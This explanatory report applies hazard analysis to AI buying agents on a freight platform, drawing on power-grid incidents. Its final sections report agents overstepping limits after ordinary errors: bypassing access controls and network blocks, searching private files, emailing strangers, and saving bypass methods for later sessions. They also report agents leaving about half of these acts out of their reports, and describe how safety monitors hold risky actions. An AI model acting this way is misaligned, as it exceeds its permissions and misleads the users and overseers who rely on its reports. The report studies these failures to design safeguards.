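The analysts restate each hazard as a safety constraint that forbids it. For example, buyers must not hold slots without loads while other loads wait. In case this happens anyway, they add a second constraint that the platform must detect these holds and free the slots. They don't yet choose how the platform will do this, because an early choice could rule out a better one.

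### Who controls what

The analysts next draw every controller, the actions it can take and the information it gets back. In the freight drawing, the duty staff are at the top and can freeze and reopen bookings. Below them, the platform's software accepts or refuses bookings and can release holds. Below that, buying agents hold slots, confirm, cancel and bid, while hauliers' agents offer slots, confirm and withdraw. Each shipper controls its own agent through instructions and spending limits. An arrow means only that one party can send another an instruction, which the recipient might not obey.

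Drawing the diagram already exposes a flaw. A buying agent can see how many slots are free, but not how many of the taken ones have a load behind them, so after a storm it cannot tell a real shortage from hoarding. The platform's software can release spare holds, but nobody tells it which ones are spare. The designers can fix this in the design by requiring a load number with every hold.

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping similar controllers, such as the pilots on a flight deck, to keep the drawing manageable. But if the analysts put all 1,000 buyers into one box, the drawing will leave out the relations between buyers, which is where an interaction crisis starts. They should draw at least two buyers from different developers side by side, both acting on the same slots.

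### Five dangers on the freight platform

The analysts then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when it should.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Each entry must state the context in which the action is dangerous, because almost no action is always dangerous. Holding a slot, for example, is harmless when demand is low. The analysts assume the worst case and keep an entry on the list even if it seems unlikely or a safeguard already exists. They therefore don't need probabilities, which nobody could provide for crises that have never happened.

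| Danger | Unsafe control action | How it happens although every part works | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | A buying agent holds three slots for one load when the board is nearly empty (given wrongly) | Each agent protects its own shipper and cannot tell hoarding from a real shortage | Buyers may hold slots only for loads they have |
| Mass switching | A buying agent moves its load to a cheaper haulier while hundreds of others do the same (given wrongly) | The agents react to the same price at the same moment | Bookings must not move between hauliers faster than hauliers can move lorries |
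| Mutual waiting | Neither the buyer's agent nor the haulier's confirms (not given) | One pays only after the haulier commits a lorry, and the other commits a lorry only after payment | One party must commit first, within a fixed time |
| Late cancellation | A buying agent gives back spare slots an hour before departure (given too late) | It prudently waits until its own load is safe | Buyers must return spare slots while others can still use them |
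| Reopening too soon | The staff end a booking freeze while buyers still hold spare slots (stopped too soon) | The board looks calm because of the freeze, and the staff take this for the end of the rush | A freeze must last until the spare slots are back on the board |

Reid and colleagues describe mass switching by agents that shop for insurance or energy on behalf of consumers. One seller cuts its price a little and many agents move to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to whichever seller is now cheapest, and that seller raises its price in turn. Every agent is doing its job of finding its user a good price.

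Mutual waiting can tie up many slots even when it is rare. Suppose that 2% of the platform's 6,000 bookings an hour pair a buyer and a haulier whose rules clash in this way, locking 120 slots an hour. If holds never lapse, the total reaches 960 slots after eight hours, almost a third of the board. If unconfirmed holds lapse after ten minutes, only about 20 slots are locked at any moment.

The freeze is a safeguard, but it also creates the danger of reopening too soon. The drawing should therefore include safeguards too. The handbook describes an airliner with valves meant to clear smoke from a malfunctioning battery. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves, so they did not move.

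### Why broken parts are the wrong place to start

Two older methods are in wide use. In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, engineers list a system's components, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. They can then calculate the accident's probability. If a booking server fails on one day in 1,000 and its backup fails, independently, on one day in 1,000, both will be down on one day in a million.

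The freight platform's engineers should use these methods for their servers, but the methods are much weaker for agents. According to Leveson and Thomas, methods that analyze a system part by part work if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them. Buying agents meet none of these conditions.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents hoards on 5% of days. If they did so independently, about 50 would hoard on a typical day, with a standard deviation of about 7, and a day with 500 hoarders would be practically impossible. Suppose instead that storms come on 5% of days, and that every agent hoards during storms and at no other time. Testing agents one at a time would still give a rate of 5% for each, but all 1,000 would hoard together on one day in twenty. An engineer could add "all buyers hoard at once" to a fault tree, but would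 first have to think of it some other way, because no part has failed.

Accidents of this type are familiar outside AI. Leveson and Thomas recount how a car-rental firm in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on the state's ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as designed. An FMEA of the device would have covered a sensor that failed to detect movement, but here the sensor detected movement correctly.

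Probability estimates can be misleading even for accidents in which a part fails. The manufacturer of that airliner's batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### How the methods compare on the same system

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons deserve more weight, and their results are less one-sided.

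Sulaman, of Lund University, carried out an FMEA of a forward collision avoidance system and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. The two gave similar results. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) found that STPA with its security extension could take longer than a version of FMEA that also covers security weaknesses, but could help analysts identify more hazards. This supports half of the handbook's claim and contradicts the half about cost. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what follows if each function of a system fails. It favours STPA for safety-critical systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems.

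Kim's slides on using STPA for subsea equipment relay two cases from larger programmes. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus other hazards. The American missile defence system had already been through the standard analyses when two people spent three months on an STPA. They found so many flaws that the programme delayed deployment by six months to fix them.

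None of these comparisons had the true list of dangers to check results against, so a longer list may contain more real dangers or only divide the same ones more finely. The choice of system matters too. Safety engineers discussed one such comparison in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a mailing-list thread about the aerospace industry's guideline for safety assessment. One noted that the comparison had merely rerun the guideline's own worked example. Another was wary of generalising from it, although he agreed that engineers had to do better than the traditional methods.

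None of these systems was a market of agents from independent firms either, so the studies do not establish that STPA would find more of the freight platform's dangers than an FMEA by equally good engineers. The better reason to use STPA is that it makes analysts look at actions that are correct in themselves but harmful in context, and all five dangers in the freight table are of that kind.

### Who can act on each danger

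Identifying a danger helps little until someone is responsible for dealing with it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. In federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules, as on the freight platform. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority covers both sides.

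Under federated governance, participants can act at three layers. The deploying organisation controls its own agent. The agreement binds all the participants, for example on conduct, liability and disputes. The infrastructure is the technical system they share, including its message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The freight dangers divide between these layers as follows.

| Danger | Deploying organisation | Agreement | Infrastructure |
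|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Little, since a buyer that holds back loses slots to the others | Holds only for real loads, with a penalty for invented ones | A count of holds per buyer, and refusal of any excess |
| Mass switching | Some variation in when its agent looks for a better price | Notice before a buyer moves a confirmed load | A delay on switches when many come at once |
| Mutual waiting | A time limit on its own agent's waiting | A rule on who commits first | Automatic lapse of unconfirmed holds |
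| Late cancellation | An instruction to cancel spare slots early | A fee that rises as departure approaches | Immediate return of cancelled slots to the board |
| Reopening too soon | Nothing | A duty on buyers to declare spare holds | A count of spare holds for the staff who reopen |

A developer gains from a safeguard against mutual waiting, because an agent that stops waiting after ten minutes can book another lorry. But a safeguard against hoarding, such as letting an agent hold only one slot in a storm, puts the developer at a disadvantage. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which respect a shared resource are soon outdone by those that do not. Developers will not keep adopting such a safeguard voluntarily, so the agreement has to require it of everybody.

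The agreement also has to settle what words mean. Reid and colleagues point out that two agents can exchange a correctly formatted message and still understand a field such as "deadline" differently. A shipper may mean the time by which the goods must arrive, and a haulier the time at which the lorry must leave. The platform's software will accept the message because the format is correct.

The answers change at the other two tiers. A large shipper that runs fifty buying agents of its own can prevent hoarding among them by having one system assign slots to loads. If agents book directly on hauliers' public websites, nobody can count the holds across all the sites and there is no agreement to enforce. Nobody is then responsible for preventing hoarding, and a shipper can only limit what its own agent may do and cap what it may commit. This is still useful to know because it shows policymakers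 where nobody is in a position to act.

A firm can be wrong about its tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed for human customers is no longer governed by a single organization once a customer sends an agent to use it. An agent can also leave the platform mid-deal if its partner suggests finishing the booking through an outside messaging service. The platform's rules don't apply there, so its operator should reassign the dangers when it sees in its logs that agents have started doing this.

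### How to tell that the list is incomplete

The handbook describes the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe as provably complete. That guarantee covers each action the analysts have drawn, but not the controllers they left out. The analysts must also think of the contexts themselves, as someone did in adding "while hundreds of others do the same" to the freight table.

An unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards is one sign that the list is incomplete. The freight analysts would find such an action when they reached bidding. A buying agent that raises its bid while its rivals raise theirs can cost shippers a great deal of money without creating spare holds, overwhelming a haulier or leaving a load without a lorry. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find such an action to go back and look for the missing hazard. The freight analysts would then add a fourth hazard,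 that slots sell for far more than moving the loads is worth.

Once the platform is running, the logs provide another check. If they show a type of message or action that is not on the drawing, the drawing is out of date. Reid and colleagues note that agents can pick up new tools and channels while they run, so this will happen regularly. They also observe that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities in advance, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent.

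A rough estimate of what is missing comes from having two teams work separately. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one team lists *a* dangers, the other lists *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

With 20 dangers on one list, 15 on the other and 10 on both, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated, but they rarely are, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so five is best read as a minimum. Two teams that both draft their lists with language models may have the same problem. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 models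 in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Some crises will therefore have causes that nobody wrote down, and a safeguard that works only against named causes will fail against them. Hazards are a better basis for safeguards because there are few of them and they don't specify a cause. Designers can overlook a hazard too, as happened with rising voltage in Iberia's main defences, but they can still limit the loss. If the platform capped every buyer at twice its normal rate of six bookings an hour, the 1,000 agents could commit shippers to at most about £6m an hour at the usual price, whatever the cause.

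## Choosing a safe default

A cap on bookings limits what agents can spend in a crisis, but each agent still needs a safe default for when it does not know what is going on, for instance because its partner has stopped answering or the board has gone blank. Since any lack of information triggers this default, it can also help in crises nobody foresaw.

Designers have to turn "does not know what is going on" into a condition that a program can check, such as 60 seconds without a reply, or a reply that contradicts an earlier one. They should put the check and the default into ordinary code that runs beside the language model, because a model that has misread a situation may not detect its error. Designers can also plan more easily for several hundred agents that follow a known rule than for several hundred that improvise.

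### Four candidates

Suppose the platform has reserved a slot for a buying agent and the haulier's agent then stops answering. The buying agent could do one of four things:

- **Stop.** The agent does nothing further. This is the simplest default, but the reservation stays on the platform with nobody attending to it, and the shipper may still expect a lorry.
- **Hold.** The agent keeps the slot, starts nothing new and waits for a fixed time, ready to resume. This works only if the goods can wait too.
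- **Carry on with the last agreed plan.** The agent confirms, pays and tells the shipper to load. This suits cases in which both sides settled the plan before they lost contact, since each can predict what the other will do. It works badly if the motorway has closed in the meantime.
- **Undo.** The agent goes back to the last point at which everything was in order, here by releasing the slot. Undoing a step often needs the help of the partner that has gone silent. An agent can release a reservation alone, but only the haulier can refund a payment.

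### Situations with no safe state

A design is fail-safe if a fault moves the system into a state where it can do no harm. On most trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies the brakes and stops the train. An airliner in flight has no such state, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. Usually this is because several computers do the same job, and the others can continue if one fails.

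Whether stopping is safe can also change from one minute to the next. A driverless car can stop safely in a car park, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. A stopped car can also block other traffic, as Waymo's driverless taxis did when they stalled in San Francisco in December 2025.

A buying agent that has promised nothing can simply stop. But if refrigerated vaccines are already on the loading bay when the haulier stops responding, waiting may spoil the vaccines, and booking a second lorry may make the shipper pay twice. The agent therefore needs a fail-operational design, one that lets it continue after a failure, such as by having a telephone number for the haulier's office or a standing arrangement with another haulier. The backup must not fail for the same reason as the original. For example, a backup agent built on the same language model may misread the same message in the same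 way.

Spare arrangements cost money, so it is often better to shorten the time an agent spends without a safe state. For example, a buying agent could tell the shipper to bring out the vaccines only after the haulier has confirmed. If the haulier stops responding before that, the vaccines are still in the cold store and the agent can safely wait.

### One silent haulier

Designers can choose between defaults partly by comparing their expected costs. Suppose that a haulier's agent goes silent before confirming a £500 booking. Either the haulier's system has failed and no lorry will come, or the agent is only slow. Confirming and paying costs the shipper £500 if the system has failed and nothing if the agent is slow. Releasing the slot costs nothing if the system has failed, but £120 if the agent is slow, because a replacement slot is more expensive. Holding for ten minutes delays the load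 and costs £40 either way. In the table, *p* is the chance that the haulier's system has failed.

| Action | Haulier has failed | Haulier is slow | Worst case | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | £500 | £0 | £500 | £500 × *p* |
| Release | £0 | £120 | £120 | £120 × (1 − *p*) |
| Hold for ten minutes | £40 | £40 | £40 | £40 |

Holding has the smallest worst-case loss. Decision theorists call this the maximin choice because it maximizes the minimum payoff, and identifying it does not require knowing *p*.

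Holding also has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 8% and about 67%. Its expected loss is lower than that of confirming when 500*p* > 40, or *p* > 8%, and lower than that of releasing when 120(1 − *p*) > 40, or *p* < about 67%.

The maximin rule can lead to a bad choice because it ignores probabilities. If holding cost £110, it would still have the smallest worst case, but it would never have the lowest expected cost. At a failure chance of about 19%, confirming and releasing would each cost about £97 on average, and at any other chance one of them would cost less. The £40 cost of holding also depends on the question being settled within ten minutes. If the haulier is still silent and the agent then releases the slot, the total could reach £160.

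Suppose the platform's records show that only 2% of silent hauliers have failed. At that rate confirming costs £10 on average, holding £40 and releasing about £118, so confirming is cheapest. But the records come from ordinary days, when a busy server causes most silences. Say that the hauliers for 100 of the platform's 6,000 bookings go silent in an ordinary hour, and that 2 of them have failed. A storm then cuts the power at hauliers who handle 1% of bookings. That adds 60 failures, so 62 of 160 silent hauliers have failed, or 39%. Confirming now costs £194 on average and releasing £74, so holding, which still costs £40, is cheapest.

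A storm could instead lower the failure rate among hauliers that go quiet. If it only slowed the network, so that 1,000 hauliers went quiet and 2 had failed, the rate would drop to 0.2%. The buying agent can't tell which of these has happened, because it sees only an unanswered message. More records from ordinary days would make the 2% estimate more precise but no more relevant to the storm.

Still, holding after every silence would cost shippers a total of £4,000 in an ordinary hour, against £1,000 for confirming. In the hour with the power cut, it would cost £6,400 against £31,000, a saving of £24,600. Holding therefore saves money overall only if there is at least one such hour for every eight ordinary ones, and storms are surely rarer than that. The better policy is to confirm when there is good evidence that the day is ordinary, and to hold otherwise.

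A single agent can't gather this evidence, because at these rates it meets a silent haulier only about once in ten hours. The platform would record a jump from 100 to 160 silent hauliers an hour. It could send every agent an all-clear each minute while the count stays normal, and agents would confirm only if they had received a recent one. This arrangement is fail-safe, like the brakes on a train, because the agents hold if the platform's messages stop.

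### Three hundred agents holding at once

However, when the all-clear stops, it stops for every agent. Suppose 300 of the agents buy for large shippers and each has ten slots awaiting confirmation. Holding those slots is the right choice for an agent on its own, but if all 300 do it, they lock 300 × 10 = 3,000 slots, which is the entire board. The other 700 agents find nothing to book for ten minutes, in which they would normally have made 700 bookings worth £350,000. The £40 in the table excludes this cost because other shippers bear it.

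The other defaults also get worse when many agents use them at once. If all 300 agents confirmed, they would pay £1.5m to hauliers who may not be able to send a lorry. If they all released, 3,000 slots would return to the board at once and the agents would compete for replacements, so the extra cost would be higher than the £120 estimate.

Electrical engineers have twice discovered the same problem in power grids, both times after many owners had installed devices that individually behaved sensibly.

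### Germany's solar systems and the 50.2 Hz rule

From 2005/06, German rules required small generators on the local networks, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was a negligible part of the supply at the time. Switching off is a reasonable fail-safe default for any one generator, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power.

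According to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys, who took part in the effort to change the rule, Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity by 2012. In the worst case, about 14 GW of it would have disconnected at once. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW. So if a surplus of 2 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, the disconnections would have turned it into a shortage of 12 GW.

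The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006, but there were few solar panels then. The danger grew because more owners installed devices with the same setting. Engineers found the problem by analysis and corrected it before it caused a blackout, which is an encouraging precedent for designing safeguards in advance. But they found it only after hundreds of thousands of systems had been installed on roofs.

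The correction was slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German forum that writes technical rules for electricity networks, estimated that 315,000 systems needed changing at a cost of €65m to €175m, excluding administrative costs. Döring puts the number at about 400,000. Technicians usually had to visit each site, because only the larger systems allowed remote maintenance, and they could manage at most 11,000 a month. At that pace, 400,000 systems would take about three years. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) relays the explanation that work on the medium-sized systems fell behind schedule because it involved so many grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers.

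The retrofit ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), required local grid companies to give each inverter, the device that feeds solar power into the grid, the best response it could manage without being replaced. The preferred response was to reduce output gradually as the frequency rose. Inverters that could not do this received their own cut-off points between 50.25 and 51 Hz, which the grid operators had to spread evenly over the total capacity. Systems also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that they would not switch on and off repeatedly.

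Spreading the cut-off points can keep each disconnection small enough for the grid to absorb. If all 14 GW had been divided equally between eight points, each would have disconnected 1.75 GW, well below the 3 GW limit, and the disconnections would have stopped once the surplus was gone. Gradual reduction has been required for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire reports that it has helped to steady the frequency in real disturbances.

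A related rule had a worse flaw. Under it, many wind, biomass and other plants in Germany would shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, which happens when power is short. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), puts their capacity at 27 GW and the number of plants to retrofit at about 21,000. The solar systems responded far too strongly but in the right direction, whereas these plants would have deepened the shortage, and load shedding would have had to offset their lost generation as well as the original shortfall.

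### Virginia's data centres

A data centre has a fail-operational design, which means it keeps running through a fault. When grid voltage dips, batteries take over within milliseconds, and if the trouble lasts, diesel generators start before the batteries run out. This works as the owner intends, but the grid suddenly loses a large customer, and the drop in demand pushes up both frequency and voltage.

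On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it, as they should, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, and each failed attempt caused another dip in voltage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the standards for the continent's grids, counted six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

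About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres, though the grid company had not disconnected anyone. Many data centres had a control that switched the building to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute, and staff had to switch it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The grid coped, with its frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz against the normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage by switching out equipment that had been raising it.

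Both of the rules behind this event were reasonable. The line's controls were set to retry after a failure, and the data centres were set to disconnect from a supply that had failed three times. Two AI agents could easily end up in the same situation if one keeps resending a request and the other breaks off contact after three errors. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. The sites disconnected together because the industry had copied its designs from site to site. Although Savalia's employer runs data centres, he does not excuse the industry, and he wants it to retire the controls that count failures.

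A larger incident of the same kind occurred on 22 July 2026, when another line fault in northern Virginia caused data centres to drop 2,970 MW of demand, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen or so other states, measured a fall in total demand from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a little less than the two waves together. It recovered its balance within nine minutes. The second wave was a cascade of defaults, because the first group's response raised the voltage that triggered the second group's.

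Binding rules have been slow to arrive. In May 2026 NERC sent grid companies an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". These include collecting each data centre's protection settings, finding out how fast its demand can fall and return, and installing fault recorders. Companies had to reply, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions. Texas went further. Since 1 August 2026, a Texas rule has required large electronic loads to stay connected during short disturbances.

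In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM notes that this first phase does not cover ride-through, and expects standards for that in 2027. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and apply to sites of 50 MW or more with a connection of at least 100 kV. The draft criteria that NERC described in May started at 20 MW. Both thresholds apply to each site separately, but the danger comes from the sites' combined load. A hundred sites of 40 MW could together drop 4,000 MW, and the 50 MW threshold would exempt them all.

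Without waiting for the national standard, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve rules that would keep data centres connected during disturbances (PJM, 2026). PJM's earlier *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) put projects already under way in a separate transitional class. New rules often exempt what already exists. On the freight platform, such an exemption would be a serious gap, because the agents already trading there are the ones that could empty the board.

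### Making a shared default safe

The German retrofit and the American proposals suggest three remedies for the freight platform. One is to stagger when the holds lapse. If all 3,000 lapse after exactly ten minutes, the slots return together and set off a new rush. If the lapse times are spread evenly between 5 and 15 minutes, 300 slots return each minute, still three times the normal booking rate. Spreading them over 30 minutes would reduce this to the normal 100 a minute, but some shippers would wait a long time.

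The platform should assign these times itself. If developers choose, each has a reason to pick whatever suits its own agent, and many will copy the value in a popular software package. In Germany, the grid operators decided which cut-off point each inverter received. The return to normal should be staggered too. FERC has asked PJM about ride-through, and also whether it needs limits on how quickly large loads change their demand and rules on how they come back (Egan and Choi, 2026, slides for a PJM committee).

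Staggering the end of the holds doesn't free any slots during the ten minutes when the board is locked. That requires a cap on the total held. Suppose the platform allows unconfirmed holds on at most 1,500 slots. Each of the 300 agents then keeps five slots and releases five, and half the board stays open to the others. In the worst case, an agent's shippers pay 5 × £40 + 5 × £120 = £800, compared with £400 if the agent had held all ten. The cap moves some of the cost of the silence back to the shippers whose bookings are in doubt, which seems fair. As with other limits on hoarding, the platform has to enforce it.

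A graded response avoids a sudden change at any one point. For example, agents could keep all their holds while less than 20% of the board is on hold, and none at 80%, with a steady reduction in between. If *s* is the percentage on hold, the share of its slots that each agent keeps is:

*f* = (80 − *s*) / 60

Together, the 300 agents want to hold the whole board, so *s* = 100 × *f*. Both equations are true when *f* is one half and *s* is 50, so the rush settles with half the board free. This assumes that every agent sees the current figure. If the figure is a minute old, all the agents may release too much and then take too much back, so they should adjust in small steps and at different times.

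The platform also needs to know what defaults its users' agents have. Savalia describes a useful practice in Texas, where ERCOT tells grid planners to assume that a data centre whose settings are in doubt will disconnect during a brief dip to below 75% of normal voltage and stay off. An owner who can demonstrate better performance gets credit for it. The platform could likewise assume that an agent will hold every slot it can unless its developer has declared and demonstrated another default, and give undeclared agents a smaller allowance. A developer that replaces its agent's model would have to declare again, much as NERC wants a data centre to be reviewed again when its settings change.

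Even a good default may need changing as more agents adopt it. Slides from a February 2026 conference (NERC, 2026) list 5,728 MW of large loads operating in Texas and another 17,181 MW at various stages of approval. If all of that were built, the same settings would affect four times as much demand. Agents are easier to change than rooftop inverters because a developer can update them all in an afternoon, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

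### A checklist for a default

The ten-minute hold can be judged by four questions that apply to any default.

1. **Does it work without communication?** The agent must be able to carry out the default with every link down. Holding passes if the code beside the language model runs its own clock and the platform lets the reservation lapse without hearing from anyone. The graded response needs a figure from the platform, so an agent that cannot get one should fall back on a small fixed number of holds.

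2. **Does it work whatever the partner does?** Holding costs £40 whether the haulier has failed or is slow. But a haulier's agent could keep replying that it needs one more minute, through a bug or to stop the buyer from going elsewhere. The ten minutes should therefore run from the first missed reply, and no message short of a confirmation should extend them.

3. **Does it work when everyone does it?** The designers multiply the default by the number of agents that might use it at once and compare the result with what the system can absorb. For German solar power that was 14 GW against 3 GW. For the freight platform it is 3,000 held slots against a board of 3,000, so holding fails without the cap.

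4. **Does it last as long as help takes to arrive?** A data centre's batteries need to last only until the diesel generators start. At £4 a minute, a hold of 30 minutes costs £120, as much as releasing the slot at its worst. If the duty staff might take longer than that to reach a booking, the agent must be able to end the hold safely without them.

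## What to do when a partner behaves unexpectedly

A ten-minute hold deals with a haulier's agent that goes silent. A partner can also keep answering but behave strangely, for example by withdrawing a slot it has just confirmed, quoting £5,000 for a £500 run or asking the same question for the ninth time. The buying agent can tell that this is unusual, but not whether the partner has failed, made a mistake or simply works differently. Designers write fallback protocols for these cases, and must decide what should trigger them and how drastic the early steps may be.

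### Noticing an odd partner

Rule breaches are the easiest to detect. A confirmation has to name a lorry, a price and a collection time, and a confirmed slot has to stay confirmed. Ordinary code can check each message against the agreed format and the partner's earlier messages.

Behaviour that is allowed but unusual is harder to detect, because the agent needs a record of what is usual. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a security framework from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, builds such a record for a firm's own agents. It groups past tasks by purpose and, for each harmless run, records the number of tool calls, the number of those calls that change data or contact an outsider, and the amount of text the model processed. It sets the alarm threshold for each measure at the 95th percentile. A buying agent could keep similar records for its partners, such as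 messages per booking or price changes. But a 95th-percentile threshold will flag about one normal case in twenty.

Loops leave a different trace. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) detects an agent's collapse into incoherent repetition by tracking the entropy of its recent tool calls, a measure of their variety. A buying agent can't see its partner's tool calls, but it could apply the same measure to the partner's messages:

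*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of recent messages of each type. Eight messages of eight different types give 3 bits, while eight that alternate between "please confirm" and "awaiting details" give 1 bit. A sudden change from the partner's usual value would be the warning sign.

An agent can also test whether a partner's choices still fit a known pattern. Game theorists have studied this problem for opponents in games such as poker, and *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) recommends staying with the safe strategy if the early rounds show no clear weakness. Such tests need many observations, and a buying agent may meet a given haulier only a few times. Suppose that healthy hauliers withdraw 2% of the slots they confirm, and that a buyer's test raises an alarm when a haulier withdraws two or more out of five. A healthy haulier would trigger the alarm only about 0.4% of the time.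 But if each of the 1,000 buyers applied the test to one healthy haulier, about four would get a false alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 partner in 1,000 is failing, and that the detector catches 95% of failing partners and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Over an hour's 6,000 bookings, 6 involve a failing partner and the detector flags 5.7 of them on average. It also flags 2% of the other 5,994, which is about 120. Of roughly 126 alarms, fewer than 6 are real, or 4.5%. In general, if a share *p* of partners is failing, the chance that an alarm is real is:

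P(failing | alarm) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

A detector that caught every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would help far more, but two in three alarms would still be false.

In the silent-haulier example, dropping a healthy haulier cost £120 and paying a failed one cost £500. If the agents broke off at every alarm, they would waste about £14,400 an hour on healthy hauliers to save about £2,850 on failed ones. Ignoring the detector would be better, because only about 4.5% of alarms come from failed hauliers, and releasing a slot is cheaper than confirming it only when that share is above 19%.

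Querying the partner takes very few resources, so it is better than the other two responses. It is also the right response when many partners are failing at once. If 1 partner in 10 is failing, the detector raises about 680 alarms an hour and 84% of them are real, but a single buying agent can't tell that the odds have changed. The reply to its query gives it information about that particular partner, whether failures are rare or widespread.

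Du and colleagues use the same division when they monitor a firm's own agent. If a proposed action breaks an explicit rule, such as a spending limit, their monitor blocks it. If the action only takes a count past its threshold, the monitor holds it and has the agent check whether the user's request requires it, after which the agent may propose it again. The threshold rises by half after each check, so that the monitor doesn't keep interrupting at the same level of activity. Even this mild step may lead agents to complete fewer tasks. On one of two benchmarks where Du and colleagues tested it separately, successful attacks fell from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking also fell, from 70% to 63%. The margin of error on those completion rates is about 12 points, so the drop could be chance.

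### How agents improvise when a service fails

Evidence on what language models do after ordinary errors suggests that developers should not leave the response to the model, even though it can read an odd message and work out something sensible.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in a sandbox and made something fail, with no attacker involved. A web page was missing, a file needed permissions that the agent lacked, or a server refused requests because it had received too many. They define a meltdown as an unsafe response to such a failure, for example getting round an access control, searching through unrelated private files or emailing strangers. They found at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%). Agents left about half of these acts out of their final reports to the user. In 406 successful runs without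 an injected error, judged the same way, they found only one act of that severity, so the errors triggered the unsafe behaviour.

One agent had to analyse a data file on a server that kept replying "too many requests". It tried to trick the server's cache, looked for archived copies, went through an outside proxy and listed the site's hidden pages. It also found the owner's CV and used the email address in it to ask for the file. Another agent stopped at a network block, but it was running in a mode that pushes agents to continue until they reach their goal, and the mode made it continue. It then got round the block and saved the method in its memory for later sessions. In the small pilot study that compared this mode with normal running, agents committed 52 unsafe acts with the mode and 39 without it.

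Du and colleagues later re-ran two of the scenarios with GPT-5.4. Agents without any defence acted unsafely in 10 of 12 runs (83.3%) after a missing page and in 2 of 18 runs (11.1%) after a rate limit. Each run used a different task. With so few runs, the true rates could plausibly lie between 55% and 95% for the missing page and between 3% and 33% for the rate limit.

The original study had far more runs and found the opposite order. Agents melted down in 91.7% of 180 runs with the rate limit and in 69.5% of 840 runs with the missing page. But its runs also varied little. It has seven tasks, one for each kind of error. All 840 missing-page runs used the same request in two wordings, pointed at up to ten researchers' web pages, and the 180 rate-limit runs used one request in three wordings. The two teams also counted differently. Jha and colleagues included acts that an agent only planned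 or attempted, while Du and colleagues counted only those that succeeded. The re-test used one model on one agent system, while the original covered several of each. It therefore remains unclear which error is worse, but both studies found unsafe recovery without an attacker and a high rate of it after a missing page.

Newer models may still have this problem. Of the 13 unsafe behaviours that Jha and colleagues tracked, the five that depend most on skill and inventiveness became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Asking a model to reason for longer did not reduce meltdowns.

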